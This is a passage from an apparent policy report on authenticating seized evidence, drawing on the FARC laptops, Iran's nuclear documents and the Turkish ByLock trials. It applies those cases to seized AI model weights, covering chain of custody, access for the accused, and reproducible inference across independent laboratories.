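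The country's inspector general, Alejandro Ordóñez, challenged the ruling. He argued that the treaty with Ecuador covered judicial cooperation in peacetime and did not apply to a military operation. In his view, the soldiers and police at the camp had acted as first responders, with a duty to preserve the evidence while still in danger of attack. He also pointed out that the court had considered the same files in an earlier case against a senator without questioning their legality. On 1 August the court rejected the challenge, holding that even the fight against terrorism did not justify violating due process.

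Gómez criticises the ruling because illegally obtained evidence is not one of the four grounds on which the law allows the court to decline an investigation. He also finds it contradictory that the judges excluded the files but then analysed several of them and concluded that they did not link Borja to the FARC. Even if he is right about the legal reasoning, Borja's case would probably have ended the same way.

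The exclusion later extended to other evidence. Police had used reports based on the Reyes files to obtain an arrest warrant for Miguel Ángel Beltrán, a sociology professor, and had found a USB stick in his bag when they arrested him in 2009. An appeal court sentenced him to 100 months in prison in 2014, based mainly on documents from the stick. In August 2016, the Corte Suprema de Justicia excluded the stick because the warrant depended on illegally obtained evidence, and acquitted him. If a government prosecutes someone for stealing or smuggling model weights, a court that applies such a rule could exclude both unlawfully seized weights and any evidence investigators found by following them up.

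Politicians on both sides exaggerated what the experts and judges had decided. Colombia Reports quoted Álvaro Uribe, who was president during the raid, complaining that the security forces had not manipulated the computers and that "Interpol certified it". But INTERPOL had not vouched for the truth of the files. Ecuador's defence minister, Javier Ponce, said the allegations were "absolutely refuted", according to Ecuador Times' *Charges of Alleged Links Between Ecuador and the FARC were Refuted* (2011), although the court had ruled only that the files were inadmissible.

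### The same gap with model weights

INTERPOL could partly make up for the missing record of the first two days because years of ordinary use had left temporary files, dates and usage records around each document on the laptops. A seized server may hold similar records about the weights stored on it, but a bare weight file, such as one a defector brings on a USB stick, has none. The numbers in the file do not show when someone last changed them, and software normally saves a further-trained model as a complete new file.

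A forger could also train the model further on another computer and copy the result onto the seized drive, which would then contain traces of the copying but not of the training. Fifty-two hours could be enough for a modest change to an existing model. If the evidence were only a file, the seizing party could even discard the drive and present a fresh copy, leaving examiners no traces to investigate.

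The contents of a weights file also give examiners less to check. The FARC devices held 37,872 written documents, and investigators could compare the names, meetings and dates in them with other evidence. A forger would have found it hard to invent a collection of that size in two days without contradictions, though changing a single email would have been much easier. Weights contain no such account of events. Examiners can test what the model does, but they can seldom tell from its behaviour whether someone trained it further on 28 February or 2 March.

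Ecuador could argue that the FARC's documents were genuine but their contents were false. That defence would do little for a state accused of training a forbidden model, because the model's existence is the main evidence against the state. The state's most natural defence is to dispute where the weights came from or who changed them, and a gap in the custody record after the seizure makes that easier.

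A raiding team that urgently needs to run a model should therefore image the drive first and run the copy. Imaging a 2-terabyte drive takes hours. If the team cannot wait that long, it should film the screen, log every command and keep every computer it connects to the drive, since one of them may hold the only record that a clock was changed.

Unlike Colombia's agreement with INTERPOL, the agreement with the outside examiners should also ask them to examine the origin of the drive, give them access to the people who seized it, and allow them to publish the hashes and their technical report without the seizing party's consent. Two examiners should analyse each drive separately. INTERPOL chose examiners who could not read the documents, and the people who check the hashes and file-system records for seized weights similarly do not need to know what the model can do.

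## Letting the accused examine the evidence: Iran and ByLock

INTERPOL's examiners worked from complete images of the FARC computers, but Ecuador had no copy to check their findings against. When an intelligence service supplies the evidence, the accused may see even less. Iran spent years responding to documents that inspectors could show it but not hand over. Turkish courts convicted thousands of people of terrorism using data taken from the server of ByLock, a messaging app, and the defendants never received that data.

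### The "alleged studies" documents

In 2005 a member state told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, about documents on secret weapons research in Iran. Press reports said that American intelligence had obtained them on a laptop. The agency called them the "alleged studies". The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) describes more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. They covered a uranium compound known as green salt, tests of high explosives, and changes to the nose of the Shahab 3 missile so it could carry a new payload.

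The agency received much of this material only in electronic form, and the states that supplied it did not allow the agency to give Iran copies. The *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* reports this and calls the restriction unfortunate. Inspectors showed Iran some of the documents between February and May 2008. Iranian officials could read them but could not send them to a laboratory. Without the originals, they also had no paper, ink or signatures to test.

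Iran replied in May 2008 with a 117-page assessment, which confirmed that some of the people, places and organisations named in the documents existed but called the documents forged and the data fabricated. According to the IAEA, the assessment focused on faults in form and format. International Business Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged* reported that Iran's ambassador to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, later wrote to ElBaradei that the United States had not provided the originals because it had none. An Iranian commentary reproduced in Iran Watch's *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims* adds that Iran repeatedly asked for an independent team to examine the evidence and that Washington always opposed this.

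ElBaradei pressed the supplying states to let him share the documents, and pressed Iran to say which parts were correct and which were false. Iran could have answered much of that request without the originals. If a letter names an official who had left the ministry a year earlier, the ministry can show that from its own records. An innocent government can't disprove every page this way, but it can usually find more than formatting faults.

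### How the agency judged the documents

The IAEA had no custody record it could show Iran, so it judged the documents by whether they agreed with other information. It first questioned the state that supplied them about its sources and forensic tests. It then compared the documents with procurement, travel and financial records from more than ten member states, satellite images, and its own interviews. In November 2011 it found the information "overall, credible".

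Some of these comparisons were much stronger than others. The agency described its sources as independent, but it did not name the states, and governments share intelligence with each other. Ten reports may therefore come from one source. A capable forger would also use the names of real officials and institutes, so agreement on names proves little.

Evidence that had not passed through an accuser's hands was better. The agency believed that a foreign expert had helped Iran with explosives, and it confirmed through three separate sources, including the expert himself, that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. The documents also described fast detonators that would be useful in a nuclear weapon. In 2008 Iran told the agency that it had developed such detonators and could fire two or three of them within about a microsecond of each other, but said they were for civil and conventional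 military uses. After that the dispute was about the detonators' purpose, which a forensic examination of the documents could not have settled.

IPS's *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) accused the agency of making little effort to test whether the documents were authentic. Global Issues' *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* (2014) reports that ElBaradei rejected a later document, two pages on a device for starting a nuclear chain reaction. He reportedly found that it had no chain of custody, identifiable source or official markings. Both articles argue that documents were forged, though only the later one points to Israel, and its account of ElBaradei's view comes second-hand from a former agency official. Still, the difference in treatment is reasonable, because an examiner can check many more details in a thousand connected pages than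 in two loose ones. A weight file without logs or earlier checkpoints is closer to the two pages, since it gives an examiner little to check it against.

In its final assessment, the IAEA (2015) concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies.

### The archive from Tehran

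In January 2018 Israeli agents raided a warehouse in Tehran and took half a ton of files on Iran's weapons research. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced the operation in April, according to FDD's *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019). The files included about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on CDs, according to *The Iran Nuclear Archive*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center.

Israel gave more access to the archive than the suppliers of the "alleged studies" had given to theirs. The United States, the IAEA and some other governments received full copies, while journalists and researchers saw parts. The Harvard team travelled to Tel Aviv in January 2019, at Israel's invitation, to see samples and hear briefings. The Belfer Center judged that the scope and detail of the documents, and their fit with public records, made a convincing case that the archive was real.

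Israel chose what the Harvard team saw, however, and its agents had already chosen what to take. The Belfer Center's *Iran's Secret Nuclear Documents* puts the amount they took at 20 per cent of what the warehouse held. The agents believed they had a representative sample, according to NTI's *Risky Business*, but only Iran could check that against the other 80 per cent. Iran dismissed the archive as a fabrication, and some outsiders agreed. The Grayzone's *Israel Leverages Dubious Nuclear Archives to Secure New IAEA Demands on Iran* (2020) calls the documents' authenticity highly questionable and suggests that the theft may never have happened.

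The IAEA could get around this dispute by collecting evidence itself. Its inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths, seal the cloths in bags and send them to laboratories that can measure uranium particles too small to see. In February 2019 they took samples at a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran, that Netanyahu had named in a speech a few months earlier. The laboratories found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. Iran refused access to two further sites until the agency's board passed a resolution on 19 June 2020. Inspectors took samples at both sites that August and September, and the laboratories again found uranium.

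Custody of these samples began with the inspectors. They chose where to look using Israel's information, but a reader who thought the whole archive was forged still had to explain the uranium. Iran eventually suggested that saboteurs had contaminated the sites. This is the same objection as claiming that files were planted on a server, but it is harder to believe about several sites under Iranian control.

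The samples did not show what the uranium had been for. One of the two sites was near Marivan, where large explosive tests had taken place, according to a member state cited in the agency's 2011 report. Iran said the particles there could have come from a mine that had once operated at the site, and in 2023 the agency said it had no more questions about them. It did not accept Iran's explanations for the other particles. In May 2025 it concluded that Turquzabad and two other sites had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

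### ByLock

After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkey blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States. Prosecutors said that Gülen's movement was an armed terrorist organisation and that only its members used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. Early in 2016, Turkey's intelligence service, MİT, had obtained the contents of ByLock's main server, which was in Lithuania, by means it has not explained.

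The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) describes what happened to the data next. MİT gave prosecutors the raw data in December 2016. The Turkish government says that MİT computed a hash before the handover, and that two experts then copied the disk in front of a judge and a camera. One copy went to the police and the other into a safe. A forensic examiner would find little wrong with that procedure, but it began many months after MİT obtained the data, and police were already arresting people based on the data by that September. In 2017 a Dutch IT company studied MİT's 88-page technical report and found neither hash values nor an audit trail that would let anyone verify the data.

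The government argued that nobody could have manipulated the data because MİT and the police had separately extracted the same results. Both had started from the same file. The matching results show that the extraction was repeatable, but they would also have matched if someone had altered the file beforehand.

Internet traffic records kept by the phone companies were better supporting evidence because MİT had not collected them. They showed which phones had connected to ByLock's server, but a connection did not always mean that the phone's owner used ByLock. In December 2017 the authorities removed 11,480 people from the list of users because another app had connected their phones to the server without their knowledge.

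Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher arrested on 6 September 2016, denied ever using ByLock. A court convicted him at his first hearing, in March 2017, and sentenced him to six years and three months in prison. The police had sent that court a one-page table that did not explain where its information came from. On appeal he again challenged the data, but the courts neither gave him the raw data nor had independent experts examine it.

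The records in his file were hard to reconcile. The police gave 3 October 2015 as the date of his first identifiable connection, but an expert appointed by the appeal court found 380 connections from his phone line between August 2014 and January 2015. There may be an innocent explanation, such as missing server logs, but his lawyers had no way to look for one.

A report on his messages arrived in 2020, after his conviction had become final. He had apparently sent one message, in which he introduced himself by name, and received one, a greeting from another teacher. The report also included several forwarded emails, most praising the movement, encouraging fundraising or criticising the government. If genuine, the message with his name would have undermined his denial, but the small number of messages would have helped him argue that he was not an active member of any organisation. A defendant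 can't assess or explain such material in his defence if it arrives after the trial.

### The Strasbourg judgment

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against the members of the Council of Europe, including Turkey. In September 2023 its Grand Chamber held by 16 votes to 1 that Yalçınkaya had not had a fair trial. The judges saw no sign of bad faith by MİT, and because the phone records agreed with the server data, they did not have sufficient grounds to reject the accuracy of the ByLock data as proof that he had used the app. They left it to Turkish law whether MİT had obtained the data legally.

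The judges did take seriously his doubts about the months before December 2016. They observed that the later copying protected the data from the day prosecutors received it, but he was asking whether it had been intact before then, a question no Turkish court had answered.

Nor did the European Court of Human Rights give defendants an absolute right to raw data. A state may withhold evidence to protect national security, police methods or other people's rights, but it then has to make up for the disadvantage to the defence. The Turkish courts had not done so:

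- They never told Yalçınkaya why he could not have the data, or who had decided this.
- They did not respond to his request for an independent examination.
- They did not explain why MİT's lists of users differed from one another.
- They ruled on his appeal without waiting for the content of his messages.

If the defence cannot test the evidence itself, the judges said, the courts owe it "the most searching scrutiny".

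The Grand Chamber also held, by a narrower vote of 11 to 6, that the conviction violated the rule against punishment without law, because Turkish courts had treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of membership. The app had been in public app stores for about two years, and people had installed it more than 100,000 times from Google's store alone. An intact server file can't show that every user belonged to one organisation. An accuser would make a similar mistake by concluding that a government trained a model just because its weights were found on a particular server.

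### The Turkish response

Turkey's justice minister said that the European Court of Human Rights was not a court of appeal and had departed from its own precedents by analysing evidence, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye criticizes ECtHR for overstepping authority in FETÖ ruling*. A court in Kayseri retried Yalçınkaya and convicted him again, according to the Arrested Lawyers Initiative, an advocacy group. In June 2025 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises how states carry out the European Court's judgments, asked Turkey to ensure that the reopened proceedings met the standards of the European Convention on Human Rights (*H46-41 Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye*, 2025).

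More than 8,000 similar applications were pending in Strasbourg when the Grand Chamber ruled, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom, a group founded by exiled Turkish journalists. The court has been deciding them in batches. It found that 239 more people had unfair trials, according to Courthouse News' *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025). Judgments on 16 December 2025 dealt with 2,420 applications, according to TRNEWS's *The European Court of Human Rights December 16, 2025 Judgments on Türkiye* (2025). Three more judgments covered 947 applicants in September 2026, and a member of the Turkish parliament called that month for a law to allow retrials, according to Haberler's *Yeneroğlu, AİHM'in ByLock kararlarında 947 başvurucuya ihlal tespitini değerlendirdi* (2026).

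These judgments have not forced Turkey to change its approach, but they have given other governments an authoritative account of what was wrong with the trials. A seizing party that refuses all access to its evidence likewise risks failing to persuade other governments, even if its own courts support it.

### What access could have settled

Access to the originals would have answered Iran's complaints about form. A laboratory could have examined the paper and ink, or the hidden data in the electronic files, and Iran could no longer have said that the United States had nothing to show. If someone did forge the documents, access would also have been Iran's best chance to prove it.

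Access to the documents would probably not have led Iran to admit anything. Iran maintained that it had never had a nuclear weapons programme, and confirming even part of the documents would have exposed it to further sanctions. It kept denying the charge after Israel had shared the archive and after inspectors had found uranium in samples they took themselves. But access could have changed the position of undecided states. As long as the agency was not allowed to hand over copies, those states had to treat Iran's complaint as fair, whatever they thought of its motives.

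Yalçınkaya had a reason to deny the charge too, since he faced prison, but the courts that heard him had the power to acquit. Access to the data could have cleared up the questions about his messages, the differing lists of users and the conflicting dates, for or against him. The December copy would not have shown him what MİT had done with the data earlier. An independent expert might have found traces of editing in the raw file, but finding none would not have proved that the data was unedited. To find out what happened in that earlier period, he needed MİT's own records of the operation, which an intelligence service is least willing to release.

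### Why intelligence services withhold evidence

A service may have good reasons to refuse a request for originals. A printed report can carry a copy number, a distribution list or a handwritten note, any of which can lead investigators to the person who leaked it. In some countries that person would be executed. An exact electronic copy may contain the name of the computer that saved it. Iran asked for originals, as an innocent government would, but a guilty government hunting for a spy would also have asked for them.

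Describing a method can make it unusable. If an agency explains which flaw let it into a server, the owner and everyone else who runs the same software will repair the flaw. The agency then loses access to other targets, some of which may matter more than the accusation.

The Turkish government had different reasons for withholding the raw data. The data covered more than a hundred thousand people, and each user's records were scattered over many tables, so giving it all to one defendant would have exposed the others and might have harmed investigations. That is a reasonable argument against handing out the complete file, but a weak one against letting an independent expert examine it in a secure room or giving a defendant his own messages before trial.

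A forger can also plead secrecy, which makes a refusal hard for outsiders to judge. A refusal is easier to believe if the service says which item it is withholding and why, and lets someone outside the government check the reason. The need for secrecy can also pass. Israel could share the archive it had seized widely because it had decided to reveal the raid, and Iran already knew what was missing from the warehouse. If a seizing party publishes the root of a hash tree early on, it can release parts of its file years later, once its source is safe.

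### Access to seized weights

An accused party that wanted to test a claim about weights would ask for some or all of the following.

| What the accused would need | What it could test | What it would reveal about how the weights were obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the files and tensors | Whether the model matches one in its own records | Which checkpoint leaked, and so roughly when and from which machines |
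| A copy of the weights | Whether someone trained the model further or replaced parts of it | Any hidden mark that identifies one employee's copy |
| Logs, settings and other files found with the weights | Whether dates, accounts and machine names fit its own systems | The server and account, and often the hour of copying |
| An image of the whole drive | Whether someone planted the files | Little after a raid; after an intrusion, perhaps traces of the intruder's tools |
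| The custody log from before the first hash | Who could have changed the files, and for how long | Names of officers, routes and meeting places |
| The recording and keys, for an intercepted transfer | Whether the rebuilt files match the traffic | Where the listener was and which encryption it could read |
| The method of entry and every command typed | Whether the intruders could also write files | The flaw they used, which the accused would then close |
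| Interviews with the people who obtained the weights | Whether their accounts agree | The identity of a defector or agent |

Publishing even the first row can be dangerous, because a hash could identify the leaker. A developer can change a few unimportant bits in each copy of a model that it gives to its staff, so that the copies behave alike but have different hashes. A service that fears this should have a neutral examiner compare its hashes with a list supplied by the accused and announce only whether any match. The accused could leave the model in question off its list, so the lack of a match would prove little.

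If the accusation is false, handing over the weights gives a rival government a model it did not have before, possibly a dangerous one. An accuser that is sure of its case has less to lose by offering a copy, because the accused would already have the model. Other states may notice if the accuser refuses.

How much secret information the seizing party would reveal by giving the accused access depends on how it got the weights. After an inspection, it can offer nearly everything in the table, because staff at the site watched the copying. After a raid, the accused already knows which drives are gone, so the main secrets are the officers' names and whatever led them to the site. A defector can give interviews after leaving the country with close family, but not while still working in the laboratory. Network intrusion is the hardest case, because the accused most needs to know whether the intruders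 could write to the server, and the agency can't answer honestly without revealing the access it is trying to protect.

For such items, the seizing party could let examiners from a third state, acceptable to both sides, see the secret records and report only their conclusions. They might confirm, for example, that the intruders' account could read files but not create them. The accused would still have to trust the examiners, and could fairly object that the agency might have hidden a second account from the examiners. In return for access, the accused should have to make its objections specific. If a government has the tensor hashes and a copy of the weights, and says the model was altered, it can be expected to name the altered tensors or produce its own version.

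If an AI agreement gives inspectors the right to visit, the seizing party can also use secret evidence only to decide where they should look, as the IAEA did. If the inspectors find the same weights on a server, they can make their own copy in front of the operator's staff, and the seizing party's copy is no longer needed as evidence. They would have to act quickly, because a request for access warns the developer, who can overwrite a model in a few hours. In Iran, by contrast, uranium particles were still on surfaces years after the work had ended.

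## Running the weights again in independent laboratories

A seizing party can give copies of the weights to other laboratories so that they can check its claims about the model on their own machines. If the laboratories get the same results, how much this proves depends on which parts of the work they repeated.

| What the laboratories repeat | What agreement supports | What could still be wrong |
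|---|---|---|
| Hashing the files | They hold the same exhibit | Someone altered the files before the first hash |
| Loading the model | The files form a complete, working model | The seizing party supplied faulty or altered code |
| Running fixed prompts | The model really gives the reported answers | The seizing party chose unrepresentative prompts |
| Running capability tests | The model has the reported abilities | The tests miss or exaggerate an ability |

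None of these results shows where the file came from.

Behaviour is harder to compare than hashes because identical weights often give slightly different results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way for customers to audit AI providers that allows for these differences by accepting a computation as correct if its numbers match within a tolerance.

### Why identical weights give different answers

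A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two laboratories can use the same seed, a number that determines the random choices, or they can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding). But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that using the same seed does not remove small differences in the probabilities themselves.

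Those differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 2-byte number format that many models use. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078, so the computer rounds anything in between to one or the other.

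- If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, it gets 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

A difference of this kind can change a word when two tokens are almost equally likely. Yuan and colleagues recorded one run in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run the probabilities were 46.64 and 46.65 per cent, so greedy decoding chose "have" and the rest of the answer differed.

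The order of additions depends partly on batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together, because the software splits up its sums differently as that number changes. Users can't control batch size, since it depends on how many other people are using the server. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, identifies varying batch size as the main reason that online models give different answers under greedy decoding. In the company's test, 1,000 greedy runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers.

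The type of chip also affects the output, because each generation groups its additions differently. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models on three types of NVIDIA chip. Depending on the model and the test, the text differed between at least one pair of chips for 31 to 100 per cent of the problems. Even on a single type of chip, up to 25 per cent of comparisons differed when the batches changed.

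These figures are high because an answer of several thousand tokens contains many positions where the two most probable tokens are almost equally likely. At about one position in a hundred, the most probable token was at most 10 per cent more likely than the runner-up, and changing the chip typically shifted that ratio by 6 or 7 per cent.

A software update can have the same effect. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that updating CUDA, NVIDIA's software for its chips, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent, while updating from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the chip tested. Cankaya also found that one program for running rounded weights added numbers in whatever order parts of the chip finished, so its results varied even when everything else stayed the same.

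Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to rounding differences. Part of such a model consists of separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If a rounding difference changes the router's choice, the token passes through different weights, which can greatly amplify the difference.

Differences in hardware and batch size can change a model's capability scores. Yuan and colleagues tested a small reasoning model on a mathematics competition in 12 set-ups, varying the chips, their number and the batch size. The standard deviation of its score was about 9 percentage points. An accused party could present two differing scores from the same model as proof that the laboratories had tested different models. The variation on that test disappeared when the calculations used 4-byte numbers.

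### Making the results identical

Laboratories can get the same result down to the last bit if they match enough conditions. Cankaya, whose work is meant for agreements between rival nations, achieved this with ordinary software and lists what an operator has to record:

- the chip model;
- the exact weights, in the number format used to run them;
- how the operator divided the work among chips;
- the versions of all software, including any custom code;
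- the batch size at each step.

Different physical cards of the same chip model gave identical results. A laboratory without that chip can imitate its rounding on ordinary processors. Cankaya's emulator exactly reproduced 71 million intermediate values from one part of a small model. Emulation should appeal to a rival that can't buy the chips or doesn't trust them. But Cankaya estimates that it needs at least ten times as much computation, and the emulator does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, a category that includes most leading models.

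Laboratories can also use software that always adds numbers in the same order. SGLang, a widely used program for running models, has a mode that removes the effect of batch size and makes the model about 34 per cent slower, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Results can still differ between chip types.

Yuan and colleagues addressed this with LayerCast, which stores weights as 2-byte numbers but calculates with 4-byte ones. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, LayerCast reduced the share of problems whose text differed between chips to at most 0.51 per cent. Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, also fixes the order of additions in the layers that do most of the arithmetic. It gave identical text in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, and in the twelfth only one problem (0.08 per cent) differed. It was 1.17 to 3.1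 times as fast as LayerCast.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a software library that gives identical results on ordinary processors, NVIDIA chips and Apple chips, although its main calculations are several times slower than usual. The slowdown hardly matters when settling a dispute requires running only a few thousand prompts. The library is proprietary, so a suspicious government may refuse to rely on it.

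A model built for another manufacturer's hardware remains a difficulty. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) names NVIDIA and Huawei, which makes the Ascend chips, as major hardware suppliers for language models. Cooper and colleagues tested only NVIDIA chips and call getting identical results across manufacturers an open problem. If a seized model ran on Ascend chips and the laboratories have only NVIDIA ones, they will probably have to accept approximate agreement.

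### Comparing results within a tolerance

Approximate agreement needs a limit, or an examiner could excuse any difference as rounding. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate limit for each operation in the model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks the finished text instead. A verifier repeats the calculation with the same seed and measures how far each token in the text scores below the top-scoring token in the verifier's own calculation. The verifier then averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set beforehand from honest runs on various chips. In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly.

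The table shows how well the method detected four changes to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each figure is the chance that the method rates text from the changed set-up as more suspicious than text of the same length from the unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Change | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
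| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coarser rounding in the model's working memory | 0.922 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Slightly more random choice of tokens | 0.556 | 0.702 | 0.769 |

Someone still has to decide which set-ups count as honest. For this model, one common program for running the weights deviated about as much as the coarser rounding in the third row. Karvonen and colleagues reported it separately from their main results. That is reasonable in research, but in a dispute between states, excluding a laboratory's software after seeing its results would look like rigging the test.

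Comparing the model's internal values revealed 4-bit rounding after only two tokens. These values show that a model processed a text, but not that it wrote it. A seizing party could write an incriminating answer itself and run it through the weights, and every laboratory would reproduce the same internal values. The laboratories should therefore generate the answer again from the recorded seed and settings.

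Comparing probabilities also detects altered weights better than comparing text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made 58 altered versions of each of five models by training them further, removing weights or adding random noise. They sent the single letter "x" to each version and compared the probabilities of the next token. On the same scale as in the table, this method scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of algebra questions and 0.670 for comparing generated text. The probability method could detect changes as small as one step of further training, but all three methods struggled with LoRA, a form of training that adds a small set of new weights.

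Laboratories that hold both files can compare their tensors directly. The method of Chauvin and colleagues would help if the accused state offered its version of the model only through an online service.

### A procedure for the laboratories

An organiser whom both sides accept could run the tests as follows.

1. **Fix the environment.** Put the configuration, tokenizer, loading code and all other software into one package, hash it, and give every laboratory the same package. Record Cankaya's five items, the seed and the exact tokens sent to the model.
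2. **Set the tolerance on known models.** Each laboratory first runs public models of similar size and design. The organiser uses the differences to set a threshold that, for example, 1 per cent of honest comparisons would exceed, and publishes it before anyone runs the seized weights.
3. **Fix the prompts.** The seizing party supplies the prompts behind its accusation, and the accused party adds its own.
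4. **Compare probabilities on the same text.** Every laboratory feeds in identical tokens and records the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens at each position. One early difference then can't send the answers in different directions.
5. **Repeat the test with other software.** At least one laboratory loads the weights with code that the seizing party did not supply.
6. **Run capability tests many times.** Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with an average and error bars, or 4-byte calculations if there is time for only one greedy run.
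7. **Publish hashes of the results before exchanging them.** No laboratory can then adjust its figures to match another's.

The first four steps test repeatability, to the extent that the laboratories have matching hardware, and the fifth tests reproducibility. Both are needed because a fault or trick in the shared package would affect every laboratory in the same way.

The organiser should also decide in advance how many failed comparisons would count against the exhibit. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and 100 independent comparisons, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will fail even if nobody has cheated.

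A laboratory that finds a dangerous ability should publish the complete record of a successful run, unless the content is too dangerous to release. In that case, it can show the record to the other laboratories in confidence. They can check the text without generating it again, and Karvonen and colleagues say checking is often three to five times faster than generating. A failure to find the ability is weaker evidence, since the laboratory may have used poor prompts or had a motive to fail.

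### Decoy models and unaltered controls

Examiners who know which file is the seized one may find what they expect in it. The organiser can prevent this by mixing the seized model with others and labelling them only by number, as the OPCW does with its control samples. A useful set would contain:

- the seized model, twice, under different numbers;
- an unaltered public model of similar size;
- the same public model after a little further training;
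- a model that the organiser has taught a harmless but unusual skill, such as a made-up cipher.

If a laboratory reports different abilities for the two copies of the seized model, the difference is due to the laboratory's own error. If it finds a forbidden ability in the unaltered public model, its finding about the seized model loses most of its value as evidence. A laboratory that misses the cipher may miss other abilities as well.

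The organiser can also test whether a laboratory recognises altered weights. It could send the laboratory ten copies of a public model, say that five have been altered, and ask which ones. There are 252 ways to choose five out of ten, so a laboratory that guessed would get all of them right only 0.4 per cent of the time. The organiser could vary the difficulty by using Chauvin and colleagues' altered versions, which range from one training step to 512.

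Keeping the examiners blind is harder with models than with chemicals, because examiners could look up the published hash of the exhibit, recognise a public model by its file names, or ask a model its name. One team should therefore check the hashes and load the files, while a second team sees only numbered models through a terminal. The decoys need roughly the same general ability as the seized model, and the organiser may have to train some of them not to give their names.

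### When missing files look like tampering

The laboratories can repeat the accused party's use of the model only if the seizing party also took enough of the data and software used with it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that replay may depend on the model version, input preparation, settings, seed, any documents the model could search, and the state of connected tools. They also warn that varying outputs can give someone plausible deniability. An operator could blame rounding for a real change, and a seizing party could blame it for results that no one else can repeat.

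The chat template is easy to overlook. This small file adds markers and fixed text around the user's question before the model processes it. Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that offered the same public model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that three deviated noticeably from the researchers' reference. Two of the three used an older template, which probably explained much of the difference. Someone who saw only the scores might have suspected that the weights had been altered.

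Running the model on different dates can cause a false alarm. The template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the model's instructions, so runs before and after midnight receive different input. Cooper and colleagues found that this difference alone could make chips disagree on up to 37.6 per cent of problems when they would otherwise have agreed. They fixed the date for all their reported tests.

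Examiners can separate such mistakes from tampering by first sending token numbers directly to the model, which bypasses the tokenizer and the template. If the results then agree, the weights are not the cause. If they still disagree, the examiners can compare the output of each layer to find the first one that differs. Cooper and colleagues used this approach to trace their one remaining mismatch to a first-layer calculation that ReproFuse did not control.

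Missing code is a more serious problem, because an examiner who reconstructs a custom layer may get it slightly wrong. The model might still write fluent text but score badly on long tasks, and the accused party could then deny that the model is its own. If the seizing party also captured the server's memory, examiners may be able to recover the code from it. Otherwise, they should publish their reconstruction and invite the accused party to correct it.

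Logs from the original server would be the best test of a reconstruction. If they contain prompts and exact probabilities, a laboratory can run the same prompts through the seized weights and check whether the probabilities match. Cankaya points out that rounding depends on the chips and software, so an exact match would also connect the weights to a particular kind of set-up. A forger with the same equipment could still produce both the model and the logs.

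### Who could run the tests

The ISO/IEC guidelines on digital evidence list ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for the competence of testing laboratories, among the documents needed to apply them. Accreditation under that standard would show that a laboratory has documented methods and competent staff, but not that it is politically neutral or knows how to test a large model.

Government AI security institutes have more of the necessary experience. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test advanced models and have staff who can measure rounding errors and find dangerous abilities. But these institutes belong to governments that may be the accusers. The American centre is part of NIST, and in 2025 it published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models, so China would be unlikely to accept it as neutral. Universities and commercial laboratories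 may be formally more independent, but they still rely on government funding, export licences or a few large AI companies.

Balancing the laboratories' loyalties is probably more realistic than finding a laboratory that has none. Each side could nominate one laboratory, and those two could choose a third. All three would first have to pass the blind test, use hardware they bought themselves, and have the right to publish their results without either government's approval. Agreement from the accused party's own nominee would persuade undecided states more than agreement among five of the accuser's allies. If that nominee disagreed, it would have to publish its probabilities and settings so the others could find out why.

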